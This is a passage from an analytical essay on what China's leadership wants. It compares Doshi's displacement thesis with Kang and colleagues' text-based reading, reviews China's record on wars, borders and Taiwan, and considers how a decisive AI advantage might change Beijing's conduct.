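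The claim that Chinese leaders show no ambition for leadership is also too strong. In his report to the 2017 party congress, Xi set the goal of making China a leading country in national strength and international influence by the middle of the century. In his 2021 speech for the party's centenary, he promised to promote the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, and warned that foreigners who tried to bully China would crack their heads on a great wall of steel. The *Foreign Affairs* essay is therefore wrong to say that the speech mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression. Both speeches show that the party expects China to be at or near the top, though neither announces a plan to rule other countries.

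Kang and colleagues hold a view similar to those of some other specialists. In *What Does China Want?*, the podcaster Kuo (2025) compares their conclusion with Jessica Chen Weiss's view that Beijing's foreign policy mainly serves the party's survival and tries to make the world safe for its kind of government. Kuo also mentions Ali Wyne, who calls China selectively revisionist.

### Doshi's case for a strategy of displacement

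Doshi also reads party texts, but he chooses them differently. He collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping sites, and turned them into a searchable database. He gives most weight to statements that bind officials. The party ranks these, with the "line" first, then the "guideline", then the "policy", so he learns more from a change in a guideline than from many newspaper articles.

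He doesn't think texts are enough to establish that a state has a grand strategy. He looks for the idea in authoritative documents, but also for institutions able to coordinate military, economic and political action, and for conduct that was "largely consistent" with the texts, as he put it in a Council on Foreign Relations webinar.

According to Doshi, a dominant state controls others by coercing them, by rewarding them, and by persuading them that its leadership is rightful. A rising state that wants to replace it without a war first weakens that control and then builds its own. He finds three periods in China's strategy, each beginning when leaders changed their view of American power:

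- From 1989 China tried to blunt American power in Asia. The Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had convinced its leaders that the United States was now their main threat. Under the guideline of "hiding capabilities and biding time", the PLA put off buying aircraft carriers. It built mines, submarines and missiles that could keep American ships away.
- From 2008 China began building its own order in Asia. The financial crisis made the United States look weaker, and Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, told officials to "actively accomplish something". China invested in carriers, amphibious forces and overseas bases, and set up a regional development bank.
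- After 2016 China took the effort worldwide. Brexit, Donald Trump's election and later the West's poor response to Covid persuaded the leadership that the world was going through "great changes unseen in a century".

In Asia, Doshi thinks success would mean that American forces leave Japan and South Korea, Washington's alliances there end, Beijing controls Taiwan, territorial disputes at sea are settled, and neighbours defer to China. Worldwide, he expects China to hold a superior position in Asia and what he calls "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world, which might gradually spread to industrial countries. He puts the target date at 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

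Doshi's best evidence is that China's weapons matched its guidelines, because building a navy costs far more than giving a speech. But a country that depends on seaborne trade and has just become rich would probably buy a bigger navy anyway. China acquired the unfinished Soviet hull of its first carrier in 1998 and was working on it before the financial crisis. Doshi says only that the crisis accelerated the shift, which is reasonable, but it means that a change of strategy explains less of the naval buildup.

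The evidence for global ambitions is weaker than the evidence for regional ones. Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepts most of Doshi's account of Asia. He finds the global part overstated because Xi's remarks about moving closer to the centre of the world stage don't establish that China wants to be the only superpower. Paul also criticizes Doshi for hardly considering how Beijing sees American power. The United States has dozens of allies and many bases near China, while China has nothing comparable near the United States. A government in that position might try to push American forces back whether it wanted to dominate Asia or only to feel safe there.

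Doshi models his approach on that of Eyre Crowe, a British diplomat who in 1907 had to judge whether Germany's erratic behaviour was confusion or a bid for hegemony. Crowe thought a bid for hegemony more likely. Doshi admits that people still disagree about whether Crowe was right, even though Germany's records, unlike most of China's, have been open for generations.

### The 2026 letters

In summer 2026, *International Security* printed four letters about the article it had published by Kang, Wong and Chan, along with their reply, under the title *Correspondence*. In one letter, Doshi accused Kang, Wong and Chan of picking evidence in a way that made it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence, according to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*. A search for only three phrases could miss a plan for hegemony described in other words, so finding none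 is weak evidence that no plan exists.

In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object to counting how often Beijing names the United States. Beijing usually attacks the country through euphemisms, so a search for its name misses much of the hostility. In the 2025 white paper, for example, Beijing complains that "some countries" have launched tariff, trade and technology wars against China, clearly meaning the United States. When Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain and suppress China, the remark made headlines partly because he had named the country.

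Xi names the United States mostly when he is meeting Americans or discussing relations with them, and any leader would speak of cooperation on those occasions. This badly weakens the finding about his 176 speeches. Other counts of party writing show different results. *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, published by the Wilson Center, examined 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. One of their main messages was that America is a dangerous hegemon out to harm China and other countries, and the newspaper pushed this message harder from about 2018.

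Even the amount of foreign news in the *People's Daily* is a misleading measure of the party's interest in the world. Starting in 2013, the paper's annual number of articles on foreign affairs fell from more than 14,000 to fewer than 7,000, while China was launching the Belt and Road and building islands in the South China Sea.

Ghiselli also challenges the claim that China's intentions have stayed the same. In a passage reprinted by his Turin research institute, T.wai (2026), he argues that even if the goals are old, China's "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". He mentions China's clashes with its neighbours and says that many countries in the region are less relaxed about China than the article suggests. He adds that a war over Taiwan would overturn the status quo, however one labels China's motives.

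Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu had made a similar argument in Asia Times soon after the article appeared. Roy says China inherited such large claims from the Qing that it hardly needs new ones, so the important question is how hard it enforces the old ones. A claim that exists only on a poor country's map doesn't affect Filipino fishermen, but the same claim does once the country is rich enough to patrol the water with coastguard ships. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* takes the position, which both camps could probably accept, that the core goals have barely changed since 1949 but the strategy for protecting them has.

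The simplest objection is that the article's data show only what China says it wants. Gruffydd-Jones (2026) raised it in *Correspondence*, while welcoming the article as a challenge to the consensus. The article concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argues that they are at least "what China wants its own people to believe", since schools teach them to young children. Gruffydd-Jones replies that what leaders want people to believe may still differ from what the leaders themselves believe.

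Kang and colleagues had defended themselves on several of these points before the letters came out. In *Foreign Affairs* they argued that governments take great care in explaining their goals to their own people, and that even exaggerated propaganda gives clues to what leaders think. In Pearls and Irritations' *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (January 2026), they granted that China had aggressively built military outposts in the South China Sea, but said that these don't threaten any country's existence. They added that Taiwan is a special case, not the first in a list of targets, and that East Asian governments show no particular fear of China. These arguments are about conduct, so they don't depend on the disputed word counts, but they don't resolve Ghiselli's point about risk, because a country that threatens nobody's existence can still become more willing to use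 force.

Minran Liu, who described Doshi's letter for Pearls and Irritations, asks what evidence would change the critics' minds. If China's military growth, its anger at American deployments and its fear of containment all count as proof of ambition, nothing could count against it. Doshi's method could in principle show him wrong, since a strategy that never showed up in budgets or deployments would fail his test. But he draws on a very large body of party writing and admits that no master document exists, so he too could find quotations to fit a theory. Choosing which words are important leaves more room for the reader's assumptions than counting words does, though counting ignores what the words mean.

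### How much do the words reveal?

The party's pledge that China will "never seek hegemony" is a good test of its aims. Hegemony means one state's dominance over the foreign policies of others, in a region or worldwide. Deng Xiaoping made the pledge most dramatically at the United Nations in April 1974, when he said that if China ever became a superpower that bullied and exploited others, the people of the world should join the Chinese people in overthrowing it. *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* (Mattis, 2021), a review of Doshi's book, begins with this passage.

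The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, suggests bullying and rule by force, and party writers use it for what they think America does. A Chinese leader who considered China's leadership benevolent could therefore make China the strongest country in the world, expect its neighbours to defer to it, and still believe he had kept the pledge not to seek hegemony. Kang and colleagues are right that Beijing denies wanting hegemony, but it may still want what Doshi means by the word.

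The pledge is also what political scientists call cheap talk, as opposed to a costly signal, which a state with hostile aims would have to sacrifice a lot to imitate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the party has hegemonic aims. Suppose also that a party with limited aims would make the pledge with 95 percent probability, and a party with hegemonic aims with 90 percent, because the promise requires no sacrifice and reassures China's neighbours. Hearing the pledge should then lower the estimate from 30 percent to 29 percent.

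Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* argues that the pledge is harder to break than it looks. The party repeats it in schools, on the evening news and in training for its members, so a leader who openly broke it would suffer politically. If the damage were serious enough that only half of hegemonic parties would teach such a pledge, the estimate in the example would fall to 18 percent. The pledge's value as evidence therefore depends on how hard it would be for the party to break it.

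The party's record suggests that it can change its public message fairly easily. For years Beijing's defence white papers said that China had no troops or bases in any foreign country, and presented this as proof of its peaceful character. In 2017 it opened a base in Djibouti, in East Africa, called it a logistics facility, and met no visible objection at home. State media spent almost three years telling the public that strict Covid controls saved lives, then changed their message within weeks when the government dropped the controls in December 2022. Many people wanted that change, and fewer might welcome a long war. But the party can also present a war as defensive, as it did in 1979 when it called its invasion of Vietnam a counterattack in self-defence.

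The public may not have absorbed the lesson either. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (2025) reports that people are split between wanting China to share global leadership and wanting it to dominate. Schools also teach children that Taiwan belongs to China as firmly as they teach that China is peaceful. A war for the island wouldn't contradict what they learned, so the creed would hardly restrain a leader who wanted Taiwan, though it might restrain one who wanted to occupy Japan.

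Pekingnology's argument depends on leaders having something to fear from a disappointed public or from rivals in the party. If a decisive AI advantage had already made their rule secure, they would have even less reason to worry about the reaction if they broke the pledge.

A reader of the Pekingnology essay counters that countries rarely announce that they want hegemony before they pursue it. Japan said it was freeing Asia from Western empires and creating a "co-prosperity sphere". When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Congress formally disclaimed any intention of controlling Cuba. The United States left the island in 1902, but only after making Cuba accept an American right to intervene. The reader suspects that Chinese official language would look much the same whether or not the party had such ambitions.

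History mostly supports this for official speeches, though the Soviet Union is a partial exception. It openly predicted the worldwide victory of communism but often acted more cautiously than its slogans suggested. So public words can overstate a government's ambitions as well as hide them. The reader's argument also can't show that the party wants hegemony, because if peaceful language is compatible with both aims, it isn't evidence for either.

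Private documents should reveal more than public statements. Beijing publicly denied the existence of the Xinjiang camps until October 2018, while leaked bulletins from 2017 recorded exactly how many people officials were sending there. No comparable leak exists for foreign policy. The closest thing may be a speech that Xi gave to senior officials in January 2013 and *Qiushi* published only in 2019. Xi told them to build a socialism superior to capitalism. In a widely quoted English translation, he then looked forward to a future where "we" would "have the dominant position". The Chinese is closer to winning the initiative, the advantage and the future, which sounds more like success in a competition than conquest. He also warned at length about the Soviet party's collapse.

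Party language can be hard to interpret even when it is translated accurately. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a Harvard scholar's warning that Chinese officials may use approved terms as a ritual, to give themselves political cover while they argue for something new. For example, a provincial governor who promises to seize the opportunity of "great changes unseen in a century" may only be trying to get funding for a railway.

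### What each reading implies for an AI advantage

Neither Doshi nor Kang and colleagues discuss the five uses of an AI advantage, but their accounts of China's aims suggest different answers.

| Use | If Kang and colleagues are right | If Doshi is right |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment at home | The main purpose | Certain, and a base for power abroad |
| Forced settlement of claims | Taiwan, if pressure short of war failed; some room for compromise at sea | Taiwan and both the East and South China Seas |
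| Deference and censorship abroad | On core interests only | Throughout Asia, then much of the world |
| Domination | No | A sphere of influence; conquest doesn't follow |
| Restraint or sharing | Restraint towards distant countries | Technology and loans as rewards for deference |

Alarmed forecasters would most naturally cite Doshi, but he gives little support to the prediction that the party would conquer the world. His book is about displacing a dominant power without going to war. In the future he describes, American troops go home and Asian governments avoid offending Beijing, but China does not govern Japan.

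Kang and colleagues don't expect a military solution to the Taiwan dispute, but they say that Beijing will never compromise on the island and would want it even if it had no military or economic value. If so, no inducement could satisfy Beijing, and the main restraints on using force would be the likely damage to China and the risk of failure. A decisive AI advantage would remove most of both, so their argument is less reassuring than they intend. Scobell and He think that Beijing greatly prefers to win without fighting and regards an invasion as its worst option. The party might not need to invade if everyone knew that resistance was hopeless, but a surrender under that threat would still be a forced settlement.

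Scobell and He think unification with Taiwan would free the PLA from the war it has spent decades preparing for, and that China would then most likely turn to the South and East China Seas. It might later look further into the Pacific and try to make the western half a Chinese sphere of influence, though not a zone of occupation. They call this speculative and consider a seizure of Taiwan in the near future extremely unlikely. Although they are on the side of the debate that thinks the party puts regime security first, they don't assume that the party's aims would stay fixed after such a success.

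The two readings differ most on how much deference the party would demand from other countries. On either reading, the party would punish a government that recognises Taiwan or shelters Tibetan exiles. Doshi also expects it to demand a say over alliances, trade rules and technology in countries with which it has no territorial dispute. Australians and Kenyans have little reason to fear direct Chinese rule, so for them the practical question is whether the party would make these wider demands.

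*Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of research in English and Chinese, argues that scholars should define a state's intentions separately from its aspirations. This distinction matters especially here because intentions depend on what a government thinks it can get away with. Da Wei, a professor at Tsinghua University whom Kuo quotes, says China won't take over America's role because it has no great appetite to do so and because it lacks the capability. If China had a decisive AI advantage, only the first reason would still apply.

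Doshi's theory is similarly ambiguous. He says that China's strategy responds to the threat it sees in American power, but also that the party is a nationalist organisation determined to restore China to its rightful place in the world. A decisive AI advantage would end the American threat, and with it the defensive reason to push American forces out of Asia. It would also remove the main obstacle to the nationalist project. Since 1989 the two motives have nearly always favoured the same policies, so it would be hard to tell which mattered more even from a perfect record of China's conduct in those years.

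## What does China's record on war, borders and Taiwan show?

China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and left after about four weeks. Since then the United States has fought in Iraq twice, in Afghanistan and, in 2026, in Iran. People who doubt that the party would dominate other countries rely heavily on this contrast, because four decades without a war are harder to fake than peaceful speeches.

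In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery writes that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or tried to covertly overthrow a foreign government. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends 1.7 percent of GDP on its armed forces, compared with 2.1 percent in France and 3.4 percent in the United States. It has also promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first.

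### Checking the sceptics' evidence

The claim about neighbours is false even for the party's time in power. In January 1974 the Chinese navy fought South Vietnam, which did not border China, and took the western part of the Paracel Islands. The claim about covert action is false for the Mao years. In the 1960s and 1970s Beijing armed communist rebels in Burma and gave Malaya's rebels a radio station in China. Deng Xiaoping ended most of this by the early 1980s. Sceptics could still argue that the party tried exporting revolution and gave it up, but that is different from saying Chinese leaders never wanted to do it.

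Readers who replied to Panickssery raised a more basic objection, that a country can conquer much of the world while attacking only its neighbours. Russia reached the Pacific by absorbing one neighbour after another, and each conquest gave it new ones. The objection shows that Panickssery's fact proves little, but it doesn't show that the party plans to expand this way. China settled its borders with Mongolia and Kazakhstan by treaty, though both are weak, thinly populated and rich in minerals.

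The claim that China has only one foreign military base is roughly right. In 2025 China and Cambodia opened a joint centre at Cambodia's Ream naval base, where Chinese warships had already spent many months, though both governments deny that it is a Chinese base. China doesn't count its outposts in the South China Sea as foreign, because it regards the reefs as Chinese. It is still adding to these outposts. *China & Taiwan Update, August 21, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that satellite images suggest China has finished an artificial island at Antelope Reef in the Paracels.

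Even so, China has far fewer overseas bases than the United States, which has 700 or more by Panickssery's count. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's weaknesses, lists the shortage of bases, transport aircraft and transport ships among the reasons the PLA would struggle to fight beyond the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. A government that planned to conquer distant countries soon would probably be acquiring more of all three, so the shortage is decent evidence against such plans for the next few years.

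The spending figure is right too. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its armed forces in 2025, about 1.7 percent of its economy and well below the world average of 2.5 percent. This estimate is already more than a third higher than Beijing's official defence budget, which leaves out some military spending, as ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015) explains.

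But military spending as a share of GDP measures the burden on a country's economy, not how strong its forces are. China's economy is so large that 1.7 percent of GDP is enough to give it the world's second-largest military budget. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). The Pentagon calls China's recent buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*).

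The low share of output that China spends on its military is still some evidence about the party's aims. By most estimates, the Soviet Union spent more than a tenth of its output on its military for much of the Cold War. If China matched the American share, it would spend roughly $340 billion more a year. A party in a hurry to dominate the world would presumably already be spending some of that, though a patient one might not.

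China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. For decades it kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from the missiles, which was consistent with the pledge. The Pentagon estimates that the arsenal has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads, and will pass 1,000 by 2030. A bigger arsenal doesn't break the pledge, but it could make Washington more reluctant to fight over Taiwan. The pledge doesn't cover cyberattacks, drones or conventional missiles, so it has little bearing on how the party would use an AI advantage.

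### What China fought for and what it kept

| Conflict | What China sought | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tibet, 1950–51 | Control of a region that had governed itself since about 1912 | All of it |
| Korea, 1950–53 | To keep American forces away from its border and later to drive them off the peninsula | No land; its last troops left in 1958 |
| India, 1962 | To stop Indian posts advancing and protect its road through Aksai Chin | Aksai Chin, which it already held, and perhaps 1,000 square kilometres more |
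| Soviet border, 1969 | To deter Soviet patrols during a Soviet troop buildup | About half the disputed river islands, by a 1991 treaty |
| Paracel Islands, 1974 | The islands that South Vietnam held | All of them |
| Vietnam, 1979 | To punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia and deter its Soviet ally | Almost nothing; a 1999 treaty split the disputed land evenly |
| Spratly Islands, 1988 and 1994 | A foothold among reefs that other countries were occupying | Seven reefs, all now artificial islands |

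China has mostly withdrawn its armies after fighting on land, except in Tibet, but it has kept everything it took at sea. In 1962, for example, it routed Indian forces in the eastern Himalayas, announced a ceasefire and withdrew from most of the territory it had overrun.

Tibet is missing from most accounts of China's peaceful record because Beijing, and now every other government, treats it as part of China. But in 1950 it had its own government and a small army, which the PLA defeated. An agreement the next year promised Tibetans autonomy, and in 1959 the Dalai Lama fled after a failed revolt. The party has therefore conquered a self-governing people and broken its promises to them. But it had already claimed all the land it has annexed, including Tibet, so its claims are a fairly good guide to where it might use force.

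The Korean War is the strongest evidence that weakness doesn't always make the party cautious. The People's Republic was a year old and had no nuclear weapons when it attacked American troops there, and at least 180,000 of its soldiers died in the war.

### Fravel's count of compromises

The best evidence on China's borders comes from Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), he examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949 and found that it offered substantial compromises in 17. In a companion study, *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), he counted how often China used force.

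| Type of dispute | Disputes | Compromise offered | Settled by 2005 | Disputes in which China used force | Uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land frontier | 16 | 16 | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| Homeland (Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 16 |

China often settled for less than half of the disputed land. It received 6 percent of what it disputed with Nepal, 18 percent with Burma, 22 percent with Kazakhstan and 29 percent with Mongolia. It has used force to seize less than 3 percent of all the territory it has contested.

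These numbers make China's record look a little better than it was, because the share it gives up depends on how much it claimed to begin with. China dropped 96 percent of its claim to 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains in Tajikistan, but Tajikistan, a poor country that had just come out of a civil war, still had to hand over about 1,000 square kilometres. The count of times China used force also leaves out most clashes involving less than a battalion, as well as the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, because Fravel thinks China's main aim there wasn't territory.

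Fravel thinks insecurity at home best explains the concessions. Most of China's land border runs through regions where Tibetans, Uyghurs and other minorities live, and neighbouring countries could shelter or arm rebels from those regions. When the party feared unrest, it gave up land in return for its neighbours' help. It settled with Burma and Nepal soon after the Tibetan revolt, with Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and with Laos and the Soviet Union after Tiananmen.

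Central Asia is the clearest case of China giving up territorial claims to get help against unrest at home. When the Soviet Union collapsed, China could have pressed its claims to more than 34,000 square kilometres held by three weak new states. But there was violence in Xinjiang, and Beijing wanted those states to stop helping Uyghur separatists, so it dropped its claims to most of the land. Kazakhstan then sent suspected separatists back to China, dissolved political parties and closed newspapers. Fravel writes that although such behavior is peaceful, "its source is not necessarily benign."

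Fravel argues that the party compromised because it needed its neighbours' help to control its own people. If AI secured the party's rule, it would no longer need that help, so the counts are a much less reassuring guide to how an AI-dominant China would act. In 2005 Fravel expected a mild version of this, in which the state's growing strength in the frontier regions would weaken its incentive to compromise with India and Bhutan, and both disputes are still open.

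But in *Power Shifts and Escalation* he finds that China has usually fought when its position in a dispute was getting worse. In 1954 it shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, because Mao wanted to prevent a defence treaty that Washington and Taipei were discussing. In 1969 it ambushed Soviet border guards after Moscow had doubled its infantry divisions in the region. It took the western Paracels after other countries had begun occupying the nearby Spratlys. On this account, a China far ahead in AI would feel less pressure to strike, because its position would improve with time. It would be more dangerous if it thought it was losing, which fits the warning Bauschard cites of an early move against Taiwan.

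### The sea since 2005

In 2008 Fravel thought that diplomacy had effectively neutralised the dispute over the Spratlys, but he has since become less optimistic. *Things Fall Apart* (Fravel 2015) describes how China's good relations with its neighbours began to deteriorate as it pressed its maritime claims. *How Much Risk Should The United States Run* (Fravel and Glaser 2022) concludes that China's actions suggest it is "intent on dominating the South China Sea".

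China mostly applies this pressure without its navy opening fire. The political scientist Ketian Zhang (2019) notes that China stopped buying Philippine bananas in 2012 after the Philippines arrested Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, and that its law-enforcement ships rammed Vietnamese vessels near a Chinese oil rig in 2014. China also took control of the shoal in 2012, began building artificial islands in 2013 and rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against most of its claims. In 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their border, and at least 24 died. Most of these incidents fall below Fravel's battalion threshold, so a similar count today could make China look much more peaceful than its neighbours find it.

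David Kang, who also co-wrote the study of China's stated aims, thinks China's neighbours aren't very afraid of it. He argued in a 2017 book that they would spend more on defence if they were. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute replied in *Roundtable 10-19* (Brands, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) that small countries may see no point in arming, since they can't match China and would depend on the United States anyway. Low spending is consistent with either view, but higher spending is harder to reconcile with Kang's. In 2022 Japan decided to raise its defence budget to 2 percent of GDP, twice its traditional level. In August 2026 Taiwan's legislature approved NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) over six years for drones and other unmanned systems (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*).

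### Taiwan

Forecasters agree that the party wants Taiwan and might fight for it, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Even Panickssery, whose essay doesn't discuss Taiwan, treated it as a special case when replying to readers.

The Qing dynasty ruled Taiwan from 1683 until it ceded the island to Japan in 1895. The Kuomintang took over Taiwan in 1945 and retreated there in 1949, when it lost the mainland in the civil war. Beijing says that the People's Republic inherited all of China, including Taiwan, and that the war never formally ended. Taipei answers that the People's Republic has never governed the island, whose people elect their own leaders. In polls, fewer than one in ten Taiwanese favour unification.

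Beijing says it prefers to unify peacefully but has never ruled out force. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 calls for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major incidents occur that would lead to its secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". The law doesn't define when that last condition is met, so Beijing can decide for itself. At the 2022 party congress Xi said China would never promise to renounce force. Chinese officials argue that such a promise would encourage Taiwan to declare independence.

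Beijing's terms for unification with Taiwan have become worse. White papers in 1993 and 2000 promised that Beijing would not station troops or officials on the island after unification, but the 2022 version dropped this promise. After what happened in Hong Kong, few people in Taiwan would have relied on it anyway. Fravel, in *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors’ territorial integrity*, thinks a compromise over Taiwan is unlikely.

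Since neither side is likely to give way, peace depends mostly on how hard the island would be to take and how heavy the losses would be. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. McVann (2026), in *The Three Nevers*, argues that an invading China would have to do three things no military has done before. Sayers and Spencer-Churchill, in *How China Can Take a Port in Taiwan*, calculate that the Chinese navy's landing ships can't carry enough marines to withstand Taiwanese counter-attacks at the most suitable ports. Jones and colleagues add that the PLA has trouble with submarines and with getting its services to fight together, and that Xi has purged many of its operational commanders.

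Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, warns against taking too much comfort from this. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, built equipment for landing forces without a port, and strengthened dozens of air bases against attack. American help is also less certain than it was. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026), which Doshi co-wrote, argues that the war with Iran used up so many interceptors and guided weapons that the United States can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan. The report advocates buying cheap drones quickly, which is a motive for describing the shortage starkly. It also says that Beijing wants the PLA to be able to take Taiwan and defeat an American intervention by 2027, though this goal doesn't set a date for war.

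In a war over Taiwan, the United States could run out of missiles, and the PLA could also be badly prepared to fight. Xi can't know in advance which problem would matter more, and losing might end his rule. He would also risk China's trade with rich countries and its supply of Taiwanese chips. For now, uncertainty about how a war would turn out probably protects Taiwan more than any single weapon does.

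### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three stages. "Mechanised" forces have modern ships, aircraft and vehicles; "informatised" forces connect them through networks; and "intelligentised" forces add AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that the PLA has pursued all three at once since 2020.

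The PLA mainly plans to attack the connections between American forces. American ships, aircraft and missiles depend on satellites, data links and supply systems to work together. If the PLA could find and break the right links, it might neutralise a fleet without sinking it. In a fast-moving war, the information needed for this would arrive too quickly for people to process, so the PLA wants to use AI.

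Researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 PLA equipment contracts from 2020 and found AI spending in seven areas: autonomous vehicles, surveillance and reconnaissance, maintenance and logistics, electronic and information warfare, training simulations, command, and automatic target recognition. But in early 2024 Stokes saw little public evidence that the PLA had deployed specific AI systems, and thought none of its weapons had a meaningful degree of AI-enabled autonomy.

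Drone swarms are the most visible project. Chinese companies already fly large coordinated swarms for entertainment, and Stokes thinks the military could adopt them quickly. The PLA is also developing the FH-97A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Chinese officers have written about a "command brain" that would help staff draw up battle plans. AI for hacking is already fairly mature. Stokes expects the party to hold back from using AI for strategic decisions, especially about nuclear weapons, because its leaders insist on tight political control.

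The army, like the police, has since begun using language models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that named DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is the developers' own claim, and faster planning helps little if the plans rely on false reports.

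False reports are a problem for the PLA. Jones and colleagues describe faked training certificates, invented maintenance records and defective equipment. An attack that an AI system planned from those records would rely on missiles that don't work. Jones and colleagues also doubt that commanders could react quickly, because each shares authority with a political commissar, an officer who represents the party. AI could shorten the time it takes to propose an order, but not the time the two officers take to agree on it. The party could let the AI decide, but it created commissars because it doesn't trust even its own officers to act alone.

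### From an AI edge to Taiwan

If China had a military and industrial edge over the United States in the 2030s, but not a decisive AI advantage, it would probably start by breaking into Taiwanese and American military networks, where better AI would help soonest. AI that combined satellite, radar and sonar data could then fix some of the PLA's current weaknesses. Jones and colleagues doubt that the PLA can quickly find and hit targets it hasn't planned for, and its poor record at hunting submarines is one of Washington's best reasons for confidence. If Beijing could track American submarines and sink supply ships as they left port, an American president might decide not to intervene.

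The party could then try a blockade. The Irish Times' *War games around Taiwan* (2026) describes a "blockade by fire", which could cut off Taiwan's supplies while limiting the disruption to everyone else. China would close the ports with missiles and drones instead of surrounding the island with ships. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported gas and stores less than two weeks' supply. AI could choose the targets and guide the drones, but Chinese factories would have to make enough drones. A blockade would also give the other side time to respond. West Berlin held out for almost a year in 1948 and 1949 because its allies flew in food and coal. China could stop an airlift much more easily by shooting at the aircraft, which Stalin chose not to do.

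An ultimatum would suit Beijing better. Hong Kong is the nearest precedent, because China could have taken it at any time and Britain had no way to defend it. Britain began talks in the early 1980s by asking to stay, but Fravel recounts that after only 18 months it was bargaining over the details of the handover. China made no real concession and fired no shots. But Taiwan's leaders have an army and would be giving up their own country, while Britain was giving up a distant colony.

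They would also have to believe that resistance was hopeless, and an AI advantage is hard to see before someone uses it. If Beijing proved its power by switching off Taiwan's electricity for a day, engineers would start looking for the flaw it had used so they could fix it. A display of a million drones would be more convincing, because defenders couldn't stop them with a software patch. So Beijing would probably have to wait until its AI advantage had produced visible weapons before issuing an ultimatum.

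If Taiwan refused, the party would have to invade or back down. Even with advanced AI, China would still need ships, fuel, ports and crews to carry soldiers across the strait, and if AI-run shipyards supplied the ships, other countries would see them being built. AI also wouldn't give the PLA recent experience of a major war. Drones could do more of the early fighting, but they would face Taiwan's own drones.

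Winning a war over Taiwan would leave the party governing 23 million people who didn't want it. Xinjiang has a population of similar size, and the authorities there sent 200,000 officials just to visit people's homes, even though the party already controlled the police. The party could control Taiwan that closely only with an enormous occupying staff or with the automated police that Aschenbrenner imagines. Beijing might accept that burden, as it has accepted heavy ones before, but it would have good reason to prefer a surrender that leaves Taiwan's own officials in their jobs.

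The ultimatum is the weakest step on this path, because it depends on what people in Taipei and Washington believe about China's strength. If they underestimated it, the party might have to launch the invasion it had hoped to avoid.

### After Taiwan

Taking Taiwan would end the party's most important territorial dispute, but China would still have claims against Japan, India, Bhutan and several countries around the South China Sea. Fravel gives the best reason to think it wouldn't make new ones. The People's Republic had made almost all of its claims by 1951, when it was poor, and added none in the two decades before his study, even as its power grew. It also accepted the general boundaries set by treaties in which the Qing had lost almost two million square kilometres, and wrote them into detailed new agreements with its neighbours.

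Old maps don't entirely determine which territory China claims, although these exceptions cover tiny areas. Beijing claimed the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, only around 1970, soon after a survey suggested there was oil nearby. In 2020 it surprised Bhutan by claiming a wildlife sanctuary in the country's east that had never come up in decades of border talks.

Success has also raised the party's ambitions before. China entered the Korean War to keep American troops away from its border. After the first victories, Mao's commander wanted to rest his exhausted army, but Mao ordered it south across the 38th parallel to drive the Americans out of Korea. The army took Seoul in January 1951 and lost it two months later. But against India in 1962, China won easily and stopped. It had most of what it wanted there, and winter was about to close the mountain passes behind its troops.

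Taiwan would be more like Korea in this respect, because its location would give China new opportunities. The island lies about 110 kilometres from Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost inhabited island, and across a strait from the northern Philippines. Chinese submarines could reach deep Pacific water from its east coast. Scobell and He's forecast that the PLA would next turn to the East and South China Seas is therefore plausible even without new claims. China would mostly be enforcing claims it already has, against countries that had just lost confidence in American protection.

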